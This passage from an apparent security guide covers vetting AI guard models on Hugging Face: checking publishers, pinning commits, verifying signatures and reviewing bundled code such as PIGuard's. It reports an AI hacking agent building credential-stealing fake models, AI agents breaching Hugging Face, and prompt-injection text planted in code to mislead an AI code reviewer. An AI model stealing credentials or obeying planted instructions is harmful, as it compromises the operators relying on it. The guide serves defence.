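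An operator who deploys a guard from a cloud catalogue should also look up and check the Hugging Face name behind the entry. For models that a company loads directly, Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning the exact version and keeping a verified copy in the company's own storage.

### Checking a publisher

The checks should start outside the hub:

1. Open the publisher's own website, paper or code repository from an address that the company already knows, and follow the link from there to the hub.
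2. Compare the account name in that link, character by character, with the name in the company's code. Do the same for accounts that appear in `auto_map` entries and in the source of guard libraries.
3. Look at what else the account has published and since when.
4. Note whether the account belongs to an organisation or to one person.
5. Open each model name that the company's code uses and see whether the hub redirects to another account. If it does, confirm the move with the publisher and change the code to the new name.

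The direction of the link in the first step matters because anyone can link to OpenAI. The fake Privacy Filter page linked to a genuine OpenAI document, which proved nothing about who published the page. A link from OpenAI's website to a repository is good evidence, because an outsider would have to break into the website to place it. A model card can't confirm its own publisher, because anyone can write one that looks professional.

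The second step has to cover more than one account, as NeMo Guardrails' jailbreak detector shows. NVIDIA's documentation can confirm that the toolkit is meant to load a model from Snowflake, but the operator still has to check with Snowflake that the account in the source code is the right one.

Some legitimate guards will fail the first step, or seem to. PIGuard's publisher, leolee99, has an account name that looks personal, and there may be no company website that mentions the account. The operator can look for a link to it in the developers' paper or code repository, under both PIGuard and the earlier name InjecGuard. Compressed and converted copies are harder to confirm. Qwen, for example, has no obvious reason to vouch for iskiai's compressed version of its streaming guard. The operator can investigate iskiai as a separate publisher, or avoid relying on iskiai by compressing Qwen's original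 in-house.

A new account is a reason for caution, especially if it offers a well-known company's model. On November 24, 2026, a new account published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, which contained a credential stealer instead of weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation. An AI agent had built the malware, which ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and exposed its keys. Five hours later, the same account published a second fake model under a new name. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

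That case also shows why an operator can't learn much about an account's past from its current name. A long history is some reassurance, but thieves can take over old accounts, and a re-registered name can look old to anyone who remembers the previous owner. If a familiar publisher's account has only recent uploads, or its older models have vanished, the operator should ask the publisher before loading anything. A new account alone shouldn't rule a guard out, since honest research groups also start with new accounts. However, an established company's new model should normally appear next to its earlier ones.

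An organisation page doesn't prove that a registered company exists. Saraf and Balassiano point out that another user can create an organisation under an abandoned name. Organisation status is more useful for planning, because updates to a guard held in one person's account may depend on that person's time and on the security of a single login.

### Badges, downloads and trending ranks

Hugging Face's verified badge is better evidence of a publisher's identity than anything visitors can add to a page, because Hugging Face itself confirms which organisation owns the account. The badge doesn't show whether the code is safe or whether someone has stolen a maintainer's login. A missing badge means little for a small research group, but if an account claims to belong to a large company and has no badge, the operator has more reason to look for a link to the account from that company's site.

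A download count measures requests for files, not whether the people who downloaded a model inspected it or were satisfied with it. `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny` had 28,412 downloads even though it had no model. One company can add thousands of downloads if its servers fetch the guard every time they start, and an attacker can generate them with a script.

Likes require accounts, but the 657 machine-style names behind the fake Privacy Filter suggest that accounts are easy to create in bulk. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reported on attackers promoting fake game cheats through 1,559 GitHub repositories and 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, small web applications on the hub. At least one of the installers carried a Windows credential stealer. Antipov (2026), in *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд*, also described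 traps for gamers on the two sites and wrote that hundreds of thousands of stars, GitHub's version of likes, were part of the deception. These attackers targeted gamers, not companies with chatbots, but an engineer comparing two guards on GitHub also sees star counts and could be misled in the same way.

A trending rank mostly shows that activity has risen recently. A guard's rank could rise because of a good new release, press coverage or a few hundred automated accounts. `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` ranked first on the whole hub, above OpenAI's own model, so an engineer who searched for "privacy filter" that day and chose the higher-ranked result would have chosen the malware.

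Popularity can still help an operator decide which guards to test, because a widely used guard is more likely to have public bug reports and independent test results. The operator should read these directly and not use popularity to confirm who the publisher is.

### What the operator trusts the hub to do

Most of these checks end at a page on Hugging Face, so they depend on the company that runs it. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), announced on September 3 that NVIDIA had agreed to buy that company for $12.93 billion. Huang said the hub has more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users.

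NVIDIA has not yet completed its purchase of Hugging Face. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the expected date, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that this was still the target. The US Justice Department is looking into whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

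Huang promises that the hub will stay open to models from every developer and that users won't need NVIDIA hardware. These promises concern access, but an operator worried about impostors depends above all on Hugging Face to keep each account under its owner's control and to deliver the files that the owner uploaded. Neither is certain. Stokel-Walker (2026) noted in the autumn that AI agents had hacked the hub earlier in the year (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

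The operator also relies on Hugging Face to remove malicious repositories, which it did with mixed success in the three campaigns. It disabled the repositories from the JFrog case on the day they appeared, but the fake Privacy Filter had time to reach first place, and the Qwen2 attacker returned within days of a takedown. Stokel-Walker found that enforcement was also uneven for models marketed for cyberattacks. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed for unauthorised access or malicious code. In early October it removed one model advertised for offensive hacking, while others with similar descriptions stayed up, and the company did not answer questions about the difference. The fact that a repository is still on the hub is therefore poor evidence that anyone there has approved it.

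Using another hub means repeating the checks there. Account names are unique only within a hub, so `Qwen` on one site may have a different owner from `Qwen` on another.

If the purchase goes through, users of NVIDIA's jailbreak detector will depend on one company for the toolkit, the classifier and the hub. A link from NVIDIA's website to its Hugging Face account would then be less independent evidence of who owns the account, because an intruder in NVIDIA's systems might be able to change both the website and the account. A signature would be stronger proof of identity if the publisher kept the signing key away from the hub, because someone who controlled only the account could not forge it.

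## Fixing the version and checking signatures

An operator who has found the genuine account still needs to confirm that the files on its server are the ones the publisher released. Four checks can help, ranging from a hash of one file to a signed record of how the publisher built it. The first two work for any guard on the hub, but the other two work only if the publisher has signed something.

### File hashes

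A hash is a fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. A SHA-256 hash, the usual kind, is 64 characters long, and any change to the file produces a different one. Hugging Face's *granite-guardian-hap-125m / model.safetensors*, the page for the weights of a small IBM guard model, lists a 499 MB file whose hash begins with `fff79da2`. The operator can run the same calculation on the downloaded copy and compare the two hashes.

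If a downloaded file's hash matches the one on the hub's page, nobody changed the file on its way from the hub, for instance at a mirror or in a company proxy. The check doesn't help if the hub itself has the wrong file, because an intruder who replaces the file there can also change the hash on the page. Such an intrusion is a real possibility, since AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A hash on the publisher's own website would be better evidence.

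A hash is more useful to operators if they record it themselves after reviewing and testing a guard. If the production server later calculates the same hash, it has the reviewed file. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but not that it was the right file to begin with.

A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the bundled code. For Qwen's streaming guard, the operator would need hashes of `config.json` and both Python files, and a way to detect added files.

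### Pinning a commit

Hugging Face's repositories use Git, a version-control system that identifies each saved version by a commit hash, calculated from the folder's contents and history. Git keeps the large weights files elsewhere and stores a pointer in place of each one. The pointer contains the file's SHA-256 hash, so a commit hash fixes the weights as well as the code.

To pin a guard, the operator passes the 40-character commit hash to the loading function as the `revision`. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), a paper on how institutions admit outside software, notes that Hugging Face's documentation recommends this for models that need the trust setting.

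A branch or tag name is not a safe substitute for a commit hash. Bandit's *B615*, which documents the scanner's check for unsafe Hugging Face downloads, lists both `revision="main"` and `revision="v1.0.0"` as unsafe because an attacker can attach either name to different files. A reply in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* explains that `main` is only a symbolic name that the software has to translate into a commit. Two servers running the same code could therefore load different guards if they start a day apart.

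Pinning a model to a specific commit keeps out later changes, including any made with a stolen login. It also helps if a stranger takes over an abandoned account name, because the pinned commit won't exist under the new account and loading should stop with an error.

The pin offers no protection if the chosen commit was already malicious. It also blocks fixes. When netis-ai fixes the padding fault in RavenGuard's bundled code, for example, operators with a pinned copy will keep the fault until they move the pin. Before doing so, they can compare the two commits on the hub and repeat the tests. For most guards, the comparison involves reading changes to a few short Python files.

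### Code that needs its own pin

Pinning the model is not enough if its code is in a different repository. Salesforce's SweRankEmbed-Small, for example, loads code from Snowflake's repository. Pinning Salesforce's repository fixes the pointer to that code, but the pointer doesn't specify a version, so the library loads the newest code on Snowflake's main branch.

Transformers has a second option, `code_revision`, which Hugging Face's documentation says sets the code version when the code is in a different repository from the rest of the model. It defaults to the main branch. To fix the version, the operator has to find a commit in the code repository, review the files at that commit, and pass its hash in the loading call along with the model's commit hash.

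A local copy may not solve the problem either. In one GitHub issue, a user had saved a pinned model to disk and found that loading it still downloaded code. According to the reply, saving a model does not save custom code that is in a remote repository. An operator can check for this by loading the saved guard on a machine with an empty cache and no network connection. If loading fails because a Python file is missing, the copy was incomplete.

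When a guard library loads the model, the library's call has to include both pins. The operator can look for them on the lines of source code that turn on the trust setting.

### How a publisher signs a model

An operator who relies on a pin alone still depends on the hub for the publisher's identity, but a signature can remove that dependence. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard model-signing format of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The format works with ordinary private keys, company certificates, and Sigstore, a free service that lets people sign files without managing a long-lived key.

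Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documents the tool that most signers would use. With Sigstore, the process has these steps:

1. The tool calculates a hash for every file in the model folder, except Git's own files.
2. It puts the file names and hashes into a list, called the manifest.
3. The publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, or an automated release job uses its own identity. Sigstore confirms the identity and issues a short-lived certificate for it.
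4. The tool signs the manifest. One signature then covers the weights, the settings, the tokenizer and any bundled code in the folder.
5. Sigstore records the event in a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change or remove old ones.
6. The tool saves the manifest, signature and certificate in one file, which the publisher uploads with the model.

The result is small. In IBM's *granite-4.1-8b* repository, the signature file `model.sig` takes up 11.1 kB, next to 17.6 GB of model files.

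The public log mainly helps the publisher. If a thief signs something with the publisher's identity, the signature appears in the log, and a publisher who monitors the log can warn others. Google (2025) adds that the log prevents an attacker from secretly giving one customer a different signed model from everyone else's. Publishers who sign with their own keys don't get this protection from Sigstore's log.

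### How an operator verifies it

The operator's side takes a few more decisions:

1. Download the pinned commit, including the signature file, into a local folder.
2. Find out which identity the publisher signs with, from a source outside the repository.
3. Run the verification command with that identity. The tool checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry.
4. Let the tool hash the files again and compare them with the manifest.
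5. If everything matches, load the guard from that folder.

Skipping the second step would help an attacker, because anyone can sign a malicious copy with their own account and the signature will be valid. The tool therefore requires the operator to state whose signature to accept. It has no default, and its documentation says that no sensible one exists.

On its *Granite trust, safety and security* page, for example, IBM tells users of Granite 4.2 and earlier to expect a signature from `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`, confirmed by IBM's own login service. From version 5.0, IBM uses a certificate that leads back to DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority, and lists three certificate fingerprints that must appear during the check. The fingerprints matter because DigiCert also issues certificates to other companies, so an operator who saw only that the certificate was valid would not know it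 was IBM's.

Finally, the operator should give the loading function the path of the local folder. If the code uses the model's hub name instead, the library may download the files again, and nobody will have checked the new copies. The folder should also be read-only for other programs. Kliukovkin (2026) warns in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that another program with access to the same storage could change the files after the check.

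### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the holder of an identity approved exactly these files, but not that they are the newest. Kliukovkin describes how an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older version, or another model from the same publisher, and the signature would still pass. An older version of a guard might have a weakness that the publisher has since fixed and announced. Pinning the commit as well as checking the signature prevents the swap, as does checking the model name and version in the signed statement.

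The signature also covers only the folder the publisher signed. If Salesforce signed SweRankEmbed-Small, the manifest would include the configuration file that points to Snowflake's code, but not the code itself.

It doesn't cover compressed copies either. Operators often run quantized models, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory, and usually someone other than the original publisher makes them. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for such models. None contained enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and get an identical file, which would confirm that the copy came from the original weights. The format has no field for details of the computer and compiler, and only 19 model cards gave the version of the compression software.

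This is poor record-keeping, not a sign of tampering. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four repositories that had published their inputs. After they worked out one compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each layer, seven matched the originals exactly on an ordinary x86 server.

A person who compresses a guard could sign the copy, but the signature would only identify that person, without showing that the copy was made from the guard named on the page. This is another reason to compress Qwen's guard in-house and record the hash of the result.

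### Provenance records and SLSA levels

A provenance record covers what happened before the signature. It includes the source repository and commit, the workflow that built the file, and the date the record entered the public log (deps.dev, *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*). It helps when a thief has a publisher's upload password. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026), a survey of how software registries sign their packages, explains that a registry will sign a release uploaded with a stolen login just as it signs a genuine one. A provenance record is harder to get, because the thief would have to run the publisher's real build process.

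The difficulty depends on that build process, which the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades. Build Level 1 requires a provenance record. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs the record. Level 3 also requires that builds cannot influence one another and that the code being built cannot reach the signing key. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the customer trusts each developer who can influence the build at Level 2, and trusts the build service at Level 3. Version 1.2 of the framework also has a Source Track, which records whether a change to the source code went through the required review.

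These ideas fit bundled code well, since it is ordinary software with a source repository. They fit weights less well, because the "build" is a training run that may take days on many machines. Sigstore has a separate project for producing SLSA records for models on GitHub's and Google's build services. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each output, but it is a single-author draft that expires on October 2, 2026, not an agreed standard.

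Even a complete record would only establish how the publisher made the guard. A publisher could use a Level 3 service to train a guard to ignore certain requests, and the record would still be accurate.

### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a model contains and depends on. It can include the model's version and hash, the model it was built from, the training data, the licence and the required packages. CycloneDX, a standard for such lists, has a version for machine learning.

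Companies can use a model's bill of materials to enforce rules automatically. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, set up a group of servers to read each model's bill of materials before running it. The servers blocked a model that had a valid signature because its bill of materials listed a licence that the rules did not permit. The same setup could block a guard that needs bundled code from an unreviewed repository.

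The list's accuracy depends on the person or program that wrote it. A signature shows who vouches for the contents, but a careless publisher may still leave out a second repository. The inventory from earlier in the process serves much of the same purpose. If Snowflake announced that someone had altered its code, an operator with a complete inventory could find every guard that loads it, including NVIDIA's jailbreak detector.

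### What official guidance asks for

In April 2024, the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice for organisations that deploy AI systems made by others. It recommends using checksums and digital signatures to confirm where each component came from and that nobody has changed it. In July 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, published a supplement on generative AI to its guidance on secure software development. The supplement recommends that producers supply hashes or signatures for a model and its components. Both documents are voluntary for private companies.

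The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding on manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU. As adopted in 2024, it requires them to take care when they include third-party components, including open-source ones, and to keep a software bill of materials that covers at least the product's direct dependencies. Most of the duties start on December 11, 2027. A company that runs a guard behind its own customer-service chatbot is probably not a manufacturer under the act, but one that sells chatbot software with the guard inside probably is. The seller can't pass the duty on to a research group that gives the guard away for free, because the act exempts open-source developers who have no commercial activity.

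None of these texts prescribes OpenSSF's format or specifies whose signature an operator should accept. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, gives more guidance on whose signature to accept in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). It expects users to choose which identities they trust and to withdraw that trust from a signer who makes a false claim.

### Who signs models

Some large publishers sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM began signing its Granite models on Hugging Face with version 4.0, although it still calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. Cohere announced in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) that it signs all its Command models on Hugging Face.

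These are mostly general language models. IBM introduces Granite Guardian on the same page as its Granite language models but doesn't state there whether the guard is signed. The operator can look for a `model.sig` file in the guard's repository. Qwen's published files for its streaming guard don't include one. NVIDIA's commitment applies to its own catalogue, so an operator whose toolkit fetches the jailbreak classifier from Hugging Face can't assume that the commitment covers that copy. It also doesn't cover the Snowflake model that the detector needs.

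Model hubs could sign models on behalf of publishers. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle that signs each model during upload using the uploader's hub account, then shows a "signed" status. Publishers need to do nothing extra, which would suit small groups such as PIGuard's developers. However, an attacker who took over the account would get the same valid signature, because the publisher has no separate key.

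### Who checks the signatures

The standard loading functions in Transformers don't check signatures. Serving platforms have the same gap. Kliukovkin found that KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes clusters (groups of servers that run programs in containers), accepts whatever bytes the model's address returns. His proposal to add checks was still under review in July 2026.

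NVIDIA's ready-made model containers, called NIM, automatically check downloaded files against checksums, but users have to verify the signature separately. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* requires the user to look up a 64-character profile code, find the matching version in the catalogue, download the model, the signature and a certificate, and then run the tool. A busy team might skip this because it takes so many steps. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a Kubernetes add-on that verifies a model before the program using it starts.

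Signature checking is often unreliable even for ordinary software, where developers have had longer to get it right. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested whether 25 popular package managers would detect malicious code that a compromised repository had added to genuine packages. Only two verified every package they downloaded. Signatures were common, but many tools skipped the check, left it unconfigured or had no code for it.

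The time this check takes is not a good reason to skip it. Kliukovkin measured how long hashing takes on a rented server. For 14 GB of files, more than Qwen's guard takes up, hashing them after the download added about 13 seconds to a little over three minutes. For 140 GB, hashing after the download added 53% to the time, but hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%. He did not measure the signature check itself, which doesn't take longer for larger files.

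Kliukovkin argues that an automated signature check must treat a missing signature as a failure, since an attacker who can replace a model can also delete the signature next to it. A mode that only warns is useful while a company is introducing the check, but it doesn't block models that fail.

With strict checking, an attacker who damages the guard's files can't get them accepted, but can keep the guard from starting. If the chatbot fails open, it will then answer customers with no guard, which may be what the attacker wanted. The chatbot therefore has to fail closed when the guard is missing. The operator can reduce the resulting downtime by keeping the last verified copy on the company's own storage and starting the guard from there.

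### When the signer is the problem

On May 11, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, an open-source toolkit for building web applications. The packages were designed to steal credentials, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Every TanStack package had a valid provenance record that listed the correct repository, workflow and branch.

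According to SLSA's account, the attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated test ran their code with the project's permissions. The code planted files in a shared cache. When the real release job later used the cache, the planted code took the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish the packages. The records were accurate about where the build ran, but the attackers' code was running inside that build.

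Some reports said the packages met SLSA Level 3. The SLSA project disagrees, because Level 3 requires the build service to keep the cache and the identity token out of reach, and this one did not. The npm registry's provenance reaches Level 2. A Level 3 service would have blocked this route, although a developer who deliberately put malicious code in the source could still get a valid provenance record from it.

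The same could happen to a guard. Suppose a publisher signs each release from an automated job, and an attacker takes over the job and adds a few lines to the bundled code. The tool hashes the altered files, Sigstore confirms the job's identity, and the public log records the event. When a customer updates to the new version and checks it against the expected identity, verification succeeds, and the guard then runs the attacker's code on every conversation. Customers who pinned the previous commit are safe until they move the pin, so they have good reason to read the changes first, even when the signature is valid.

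A dishonest publisher can distribute malicious files without breaking into any system. The people behind `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` could have signed their files with their own account, and an operator who checked only for a valid signature would have accepted them.

Supporters of signing can reply that it still helps after an attack, by showing where the files came from and which ones to withdraw. The compromise of Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition, supports the claim about origin. Attackers published four malicious versions in December 2024. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), investigators learned from the public log and provenance records that the first versions had come through the project's own release workflow. The attackers must therefore have reached either the source code or the build, and investigators later traced the problem to the build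 cache. The later versions had no provenance records, which pointed to a stolen upload token that the project had forgotten to revoke. This evidence narrowed down the route but did not identify the attackers.

Publishers can also withdraw a bad version quickly. Security Boulevard's *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code* (2026) reports that TanStack marked the bad versions as deprecated within the hour and later removed them with npm's help. Removal stops new downloads, but a guard that passed its check at start-up will keep running until someone stops it. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* notes that models are hard to recall once people have cached them, put them into service or trained new models from them.

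A signed manifest makes some of these copies easier to find, since an operator can search every server for the hashes of the withdrawn files. Compressed or retrained versions have different hashes, so the operator can find them only if the inventory records which original each one came from. Cancelling the publisher's certificate would achieve little, because Sigstore's certificates expire soon after signing. The operator has to block the affected files by hash and stop accepting new releases from that identity until the publisher has explained how the attacker got in.

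## Reading, replacing or refusing the bundled code

A valid signature identifies who approved a guard's code, but the operator still has to decide whether to run it. For PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector, that decision mostly concerns the 973-byte model file `modeling_piguard.py`, which the repository includes alongside 738 MB of weights in safetensors format. The published loading call turns on the trust setting so that Transformers can run that file. There is no sign that PIGuard is malicious, and it is a good example because its code is short enough to read in full.

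### What PIGuard's code does

PIGuard is based on DeBERTa-v3-base, a Microsoft language model that Transformers supports. The model file has 29 lines. It imports PyTorch and some DeBERTa classes from Transformers, and then does the following:

1. It defines a settings class, which is DeBERTa's own with the model type changed to `piguard`.
2. It defines a model class, which inherits from the library's DeBERTa classifier but has its own scoring calculation.
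3. It registers both classes with Transformers.

AgentGuard, which converted PIGuard to ONNX, describes how the guard scores a message. DeBERTa turns the message into lists of numbers, one for each token. A single linear layer (a weighted sum) then turns the list for a special marker at the start of the text into two scores, for "benign" and "injection". This calculation runs on every message, while the class definitions run once, at loading. Neither needs a network connection or another program, so a reviewer who finds code that uses either in a file like this has good reason to stop.

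The repository's five Python files total about 2.6 kB. leolee99's *PIGuard / inference_examples.py* loads the guard and classifies two example sentences. Another script, `save_model.py`, reads a training file from a folder on the developer's computer. Its line for copying the trained weights into the model is disabled, so anyone who got the script to run would save an untrained guard. The loading call uses neither script, so an operator can delete both from a private copy.

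The `__pycache__` folder contains a 1.79 kB compiled version of the model file, made by Python 3.12. Python writes such files automatically when it imports code, so the developer probably uploaded this one by accident. However, a reviewer can't read it as text, and a compiled file doesn't have to match the source file next to it. Hugging Face gives reviewers little help with compiled files. On the page for one in an unrelated repository, alfred8995's *miner.cpython-312.pyc*, it shows the label "Safe" and a notice that it cannot display the contents. Transformers loads PIGuard from the readable file, so the simplest solution is to delete the folder.

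Later updates are quicker to review because the hub shows which lines changed. In leolee99's *update piguard*, the commit that renamed the guard from InjecGuard, the only change to the model file was replacing the old name in six places. The same commit also added the compiled file, so reviewers have to look at the whole list of changed files, not only the model code.

### What to look for, and how long it takes

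A reviewer of bundled code can search for these things first and then read the rest:

- **Network access.** A guard's model code has no need to contact a server while it scores text.
- **Other programs.** Code that starts a process or passes a command to the operating system needs a very good explanation.
- **Files and credentials.** The library reads the weights, so the model code rarely needs to open files itself. It has no reason to read environment variables, where servers often keep passwords.
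- **Further downloads.** If the code fetches something when it runs, the publisher can change what it does after the review.
- **Hidden code.** Compiled files, long unreadable strings and functions that run text as code all prevent a proper reading.
- **Special cases in the scoring.** A condition that treats certain words, dates or users differently could falsify verdicts without touching the network.

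The reviewer also has to follow every import to its source, including files in other repositories.

All this might take a quarter of an hour for PIGuard. Qwen's streaming guard has about 40 times as much code as PIGuard in its two Python files, probably over a thousand lines, and the Snowflake model behind NVIDIA's jailbreak detector has more than 50 times as much. At a careful pace of 300 lines an hour, a thousand lines would take about half a working day, and 5,000 lines would take two days or more. These are rough estimates, and dense numerical code is slower to read than most.

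When a guard extends a familiar model, as Qwen's streaming guard does, a reviewer can save time by using a diff tool to compare the guard's file with the library's version and concentrating on the differences.

### An AI agent's credential stealer

A quick look at the file list would have exposed the AI-built fake models that JFrog investigated in November 2026, because their Python files had names such as `modeling_evil.py` and `configuration_evil.py`.

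According to ThreatRoundup's summary of the investigation, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the models were made by ARTEX, an AI hacking agent running on GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it. The first model, `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, had its credential stealer in the bundled code, which ran before the library read any weights.

The stealer collected environment variables and the token that a program uses to identify itself to a Kubernetes cluster, then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company that lets its guard server download from Hugging Face might not notice this traffic, although blocking uploads would have stopped it.

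The attacker had also put the stealer in two pickle files and tried to run code through the chat template, the text the software uses to format a conversation. Recent versions of PyTorch block those pickles by default, and Transformers blocks the template attack. Neither protection applies to bundled code that the operator has agreed to run.

JFrog got much of its evidence from the agent's test on its own machine, including a database login and a list of the agent's tasks. The account then published nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a tokenizer loader would handle them. Its second fake model, `mistral-7b-utterance`, had no weights, but its bundled code searched for the settings of databases and messaging software that a model-serving platform might use.

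Hugging Face showed no warning for the second model. A scanner for dangerous pickle files has nothing to check in a repository without weights, and it doesn't analyze what a Python file would do. The hub's scanners had missed the fake Qwen2 models for the same reason. An operator therefore can't treat a clean scan of the weights as a review of the bundled code.

Hugging Face removed the 13 repositories the same day, and no victims are known, but more such attempts are likely because the tool is still available. According to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), the tool's author withdrew it on October 8, but the FBI says that copies and a paid edition remain in use. One of the copies had a backdoor, so some of the tool's users also face a supply-chain risk.

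### How reliable a review is

Anyone who read the code would probably have caught both campaigns, since a model file has no reason to contain a stealer or a miner. But it is difficult to get someone to read it. The Qwen2 campaign had thousands of downloads, yet Pluto Security didn't learn of it from a customer's code review. Antipov reports that the company discovered the first wave through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account.

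Reading the code is less reliable for finding faults that change verdicts. A reviewer who searched only for network access and hidden commands would approve RavenGuard's bundled code, even though it has an accidental padding fault that can make its verdicts wrong. Someone could deliberately weaken a guard with an equally small change in a much longer file. Testing on known examples is better than reading for finding such faults, though it can miss a change that affects only rare inputs.

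A language model can speed up the reading when nobody on the team has time to read a 50 kB file closely. A company could ask the model to list every import, file access and network call in a guard's code, and then check the list with an ordinary text search. But a hostile publisher could put instructions to the model in the code or its comments. This is prompt injection, the same problem PIGuard is meant to detect. The model should have no access to credentials or tools, and the company shouldn't put a guard into production based only on the model's review.

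The best recent evidence for AI in this role comes from a different task, detecting the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted detection first revealed the attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the agents uploaded a malicious dataset, exploited flaws in the software that processed it and stole internal credentials over a weekend. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered public models.

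This shows that AI can spot an attack under way, which is in some respects easier than judging a file before anyone has run it. The detection didn't prevent the theft, however. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. A company that uses a language model to review code needs a similar arrangement, so that someone reads any warning before the guard goes into production.

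Reviewing the bundled code is therefore one safeguard among several. It takes little work for PIGuard and can stop a crude attack. A guard with thousands of lines of code takes more work to review and leaves the operator less certain, so it may be easier to avoid the bundled code altogether.

### Five ways to proceed

| Option | Main cost | Test before use | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
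| Approve the code and keep a private copy | A review now and at every update | File hashes match the reviewed version | Automatic fixes |
| Rewrite the model with standard library classes | Hours for PIGuard, perhaps weeks for a new architecture | Scores match the original on the same messages | The publisher's support |
| Export it to ONNX | Conversion work, and one run of the bundled code in isolation | Scores and verdicts match, at the precision used in production | Easy retraining, and some choice of hardware |
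| Ask the publisher to merge the code into Transformers | A wait of unknown length | The old and new versions give the same scores | Control over timing |
| Choose another guard | A new evaluation | Accuracy on the company's own traffic | Any strength peculiar to the first choice |

#### Keeping a private copy

The quickest option for PIGuard, which takes up 748 MB, is for the company to store the reviewed commit locally, pin it and leave out the files the guard doesn't need. The local code still needs the trust setting and runs with the same privileges, so the sandbox remains just as important.

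A private copy should include a record of the package versions that worked. In the thread *Can't load model*, kyuz0 reported that the guard, then still named InjecGuard, had stopped loading after working for months. When Transformers looked for a matching tokenizer, it didn't recognise the guard's custom settings class. The developer replied that the code hadn't changed in two months, and both were using the same version of Transformers. The developer then posted a list of 44 packages with which the guard loaded. A second person had the same error, and the cause remained unclear.

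#### Rewriting the model

A standard settings class would avoid that error, because Transformers already links DeBERTa to its tokenizer. Changing the model type in PIGuard's configuration to DeBERTa's and deleting the entries that point to the bundled code might let the guard load, but it could then misclassify inputs.

The reason is a small difference in scoring. PIGuard applies its linear layer directly to the numbers for the start marker, while a standard DeBERTa classifier applies its own to "pooled" output, according to the documentation of Spark NLP, another language-processing library. In Transformers, pooling adds a layer with its own weights. PIGuard doesn't use that layer for its scores, so there is no guarantee that the layer's weights are any good. Depending on what the developer saved, Transformers may not even print a warning.

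A safer rewrite uses the library's plain DeBERTa model and adds PIGuard's linear layer in about a dozen lines of the company's own code. The engineer then loads the published weights and turns the trust setting off. Rewriting the code for Qwen's streaming guard would take much more work, because that code also tracks a reply as it grows.

The first test can use two results that the PIGuard developer posted in the same thread. The original code gave a benign score of 0.774 to a harmless question about a command, and an injection score of 0.99994 to an order to ignore previous instructions. The rewritten code should closely reproduce both scores.

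Two messages are far too few to find most mistakes. leolee99 also offers NotInject, a set of 339 harmless messages that contain words typical of attacks. The developers made it to measure false alarms and found that other guards' accuracy on it fell to about 60%. It also suits this test, because a small error in the rewrite is most likely to change the verdict on messages that are hard to classify. The company should add known attacks and a sample of its own traffic.

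Long messages need a separate test because PIGuard's two examples handle them differently. The example script cuts each message off after 512 tokens, but the example on the model card doesn't set that limit. When the developer ran the model card's version, the library warned that it would not cut anything. If an engineer compares a rewrite that has the limit with an original that doesn't, the scores for long messages will differ even if the scoring code is correct.

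#### Exporting to ONNX

With an ONNX file, a program can run PIGuard without the developer's Python code. AgentGuard's ONNX version works from any programming language that supports ONNX Runtime, the program that executes such files. A company can use this version if it trusts AgentGuard, or make its own. To make one, an engineer has to run the bundled code once, because the export tool records the model's calculations while it processes an example. The engineer should do this on an isolated machine without credentials.

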